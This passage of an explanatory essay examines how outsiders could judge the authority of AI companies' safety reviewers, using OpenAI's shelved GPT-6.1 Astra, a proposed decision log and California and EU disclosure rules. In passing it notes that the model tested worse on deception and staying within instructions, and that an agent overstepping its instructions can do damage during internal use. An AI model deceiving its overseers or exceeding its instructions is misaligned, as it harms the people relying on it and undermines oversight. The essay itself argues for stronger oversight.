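| Each named model, plus 50 smaller requests that all won approval | 56 | 1 | 1.8% |
| Each named model, plus five refusals that OpenAI never announced | 11 | 6 | 55% |

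The last two rows are invented but plausible. A company also has to decide on new features, access for outside testers and wider use by its own staff, and each of these decisions could go to a reviewer. The company could also stop a model long before the public heard of it. GPT-6.1 Astra became news partly because OpenAI was about to launch it.

The count also covers only three months, leaving out GPT-5.6 and everything else from earlier in the year. The company was unusually careful during those months, which followed a security incident, so a rate from that period would probably be too high for an ordinary year.

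Companies also have reasons to publicise some refusals and keep others quiet. Jain gave the *Wall Street Journal* an interview about GPT-6.1 Astra, and the story presented OpenAI as willing to give up a launch for safety. The stated reason may still be true, but a company with weak reviewers would also welcome such a story. A company with strong reviewers might hide a refusal that revealed a frightening ability or a failed training run.

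It can also be hard to tell whether a company limited a model's release for safety or for lack of computing capacity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing power. A company that adds this much monitoring may run out of chips and have to limit the number of users. An executive could then truthfully attribute the limit to either safety or capacity.

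Competition can also change release decisions. Under OpenAI's framework, the company may lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. The Safety Advisory Group could therefore find a model's safeguards inadequate in March and accept the same safeguards in June because of a rival's release in May. Its veto rate would fall even though its members were just as careful.

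### A decision log

An observer could test the reviewers' authority if companies kept a complete log of decisions and let an outsider check it. The table lists what the log should contain and how much of that is known for GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Entry | What to record | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Date, model version, intended users and planned launch date | October launch in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool |
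| Applicant's position | Whether the product team still wants to launch, before and after the review | Unknown |
| Recommendation | The reviewers' first written view, before they negotiate | Unknown |
| Decider | The name or post of whoever made the final decision | Leadership, under the written rules |
| Outcome | Approval, deferral, descoping, refusal or withdrawal | Not released |
| Conditions | Limits and safeguards required, and whether the company kept to them | Unknown |
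| Override | Any decision against the recommendation, with reasons | Unknown |
| Reasons | Test results, and any part that cost, capacity or rivals played | Worse results on deception and staying within instructions |
| Later versions | Which later submission replaced this one, and what had changed | GPT-6.2 Astra launched in November |

Whether the applicant still wanted to launch matters most for judging the reviewers' authority. Suppose reviewers recommended against 12 of 200 logged submissions. Management followed the advice in nine cases, a veto rate of 4.5 percent, and overrode it in three. If all nine product teams still wanted to launch, the reviewers changed up to nine outcomes against the applicants' wishes. If eight of the teams had already lost interest, the reviewers changed at most one, but the veto rate would be the same.

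An entry should begin when a model enters safety testing, even if nobody has formally asked to release it. Otherwise a team could show its results to the reviewers informally, hear that they would object, and drop the model without leaving a record. The surveillance court looked far stricter once its statistics included draft applications.

The log should include wider internal use as well as public releases. An agent that oversteps its instructions can do damage while only employees are using it. If reviewers first see a model just before its public launch, hundreds of staff may already depend on it, which makes it harder for the reviewers to refuse.

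An auditor would then need to compare the log with a list of the models running on the company's computers. A test like Microsoft's in India would show up as a model with users but no prior approval. The auditor could also ask a sample of reviewers whether they had raised objections that are missing from the log.

Companies would have some fair objections to publishing all this. An entry could reveal an unfixed security flaw or show rivals what is coming next. Companies could give the full log to a regulator or auditor and publish only yearly totals, then release the details of refused models after a fixed period, perhaps a year. Reviewers might also write less candidly if they expected outsiders to read their words, or might raise their real objections by phone instead. Requiring a short recommendation on a fixed form would reduce that problem but not remove it.

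OpenAI's framework already requires the company to document the reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for sensitive material. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If companies did this, the record of safety review could start during training.

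### What laws and codes already require

Existing rules require companies to disclose some information about their safety reviews, mostly for models they release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they review risks before deploying a model, and to publish a report when they release one. They must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A shelved model could appear in these summaries, but developers don't have to disclose who refused to approve its release.

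Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must explain in writing why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must send this report to the EU's AI Office by the time they put the model on the market, but they don't have to publish it in full.

OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with both sets of rules. If a model's remaining risk is too high, OpenAI won't deploy it without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company documents why, taking account of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and describes its assessment in a model report. On who decides, the document refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework*, which gives the chief executive the final say. The rule against deploying models that are too risky therefore still depends on management's judgement of the risk.

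That document applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally and, for some risks, to models it uses internally. A model that the company stops before release may therefore need no report. An observer would need data on refused and withdrawn applications to calculate a veto rate, but the rules mostly leave them out. The rules also produce a detailed record of approvals, which could make reviewers look more lenient than they are.

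Government reviewers are no more open. The Information reported in November 2026 that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI models. Without a record of what officials saw and asked for, outsiders cannot tell how many companies changed a model to avoid an order like the one Anthropic received in June.

Lehane acknowledged that frontier companies "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks, and called for mandatory national requirements. OpenAI also backed two California bills that could help with checking a log. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. Both had passed the legislature by 9 September. Auditor standards and a list of approved assessors would not by themselves oblige a company to show auditors or assessors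 the models it decided not to release.

A fairly small change to the reporting rules would reveal more. Lawmakers could require companies to report on every frontier model that enters pre-release safety testing, including those they later drop. Each report would have to name who decided whether to release the model and include the reviewers' first recommendation. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to tell a regulator whether the Safety Advisory Group opposed GPT-6.1 Astra, and whether anyone in management had wanted to launch it anyway.
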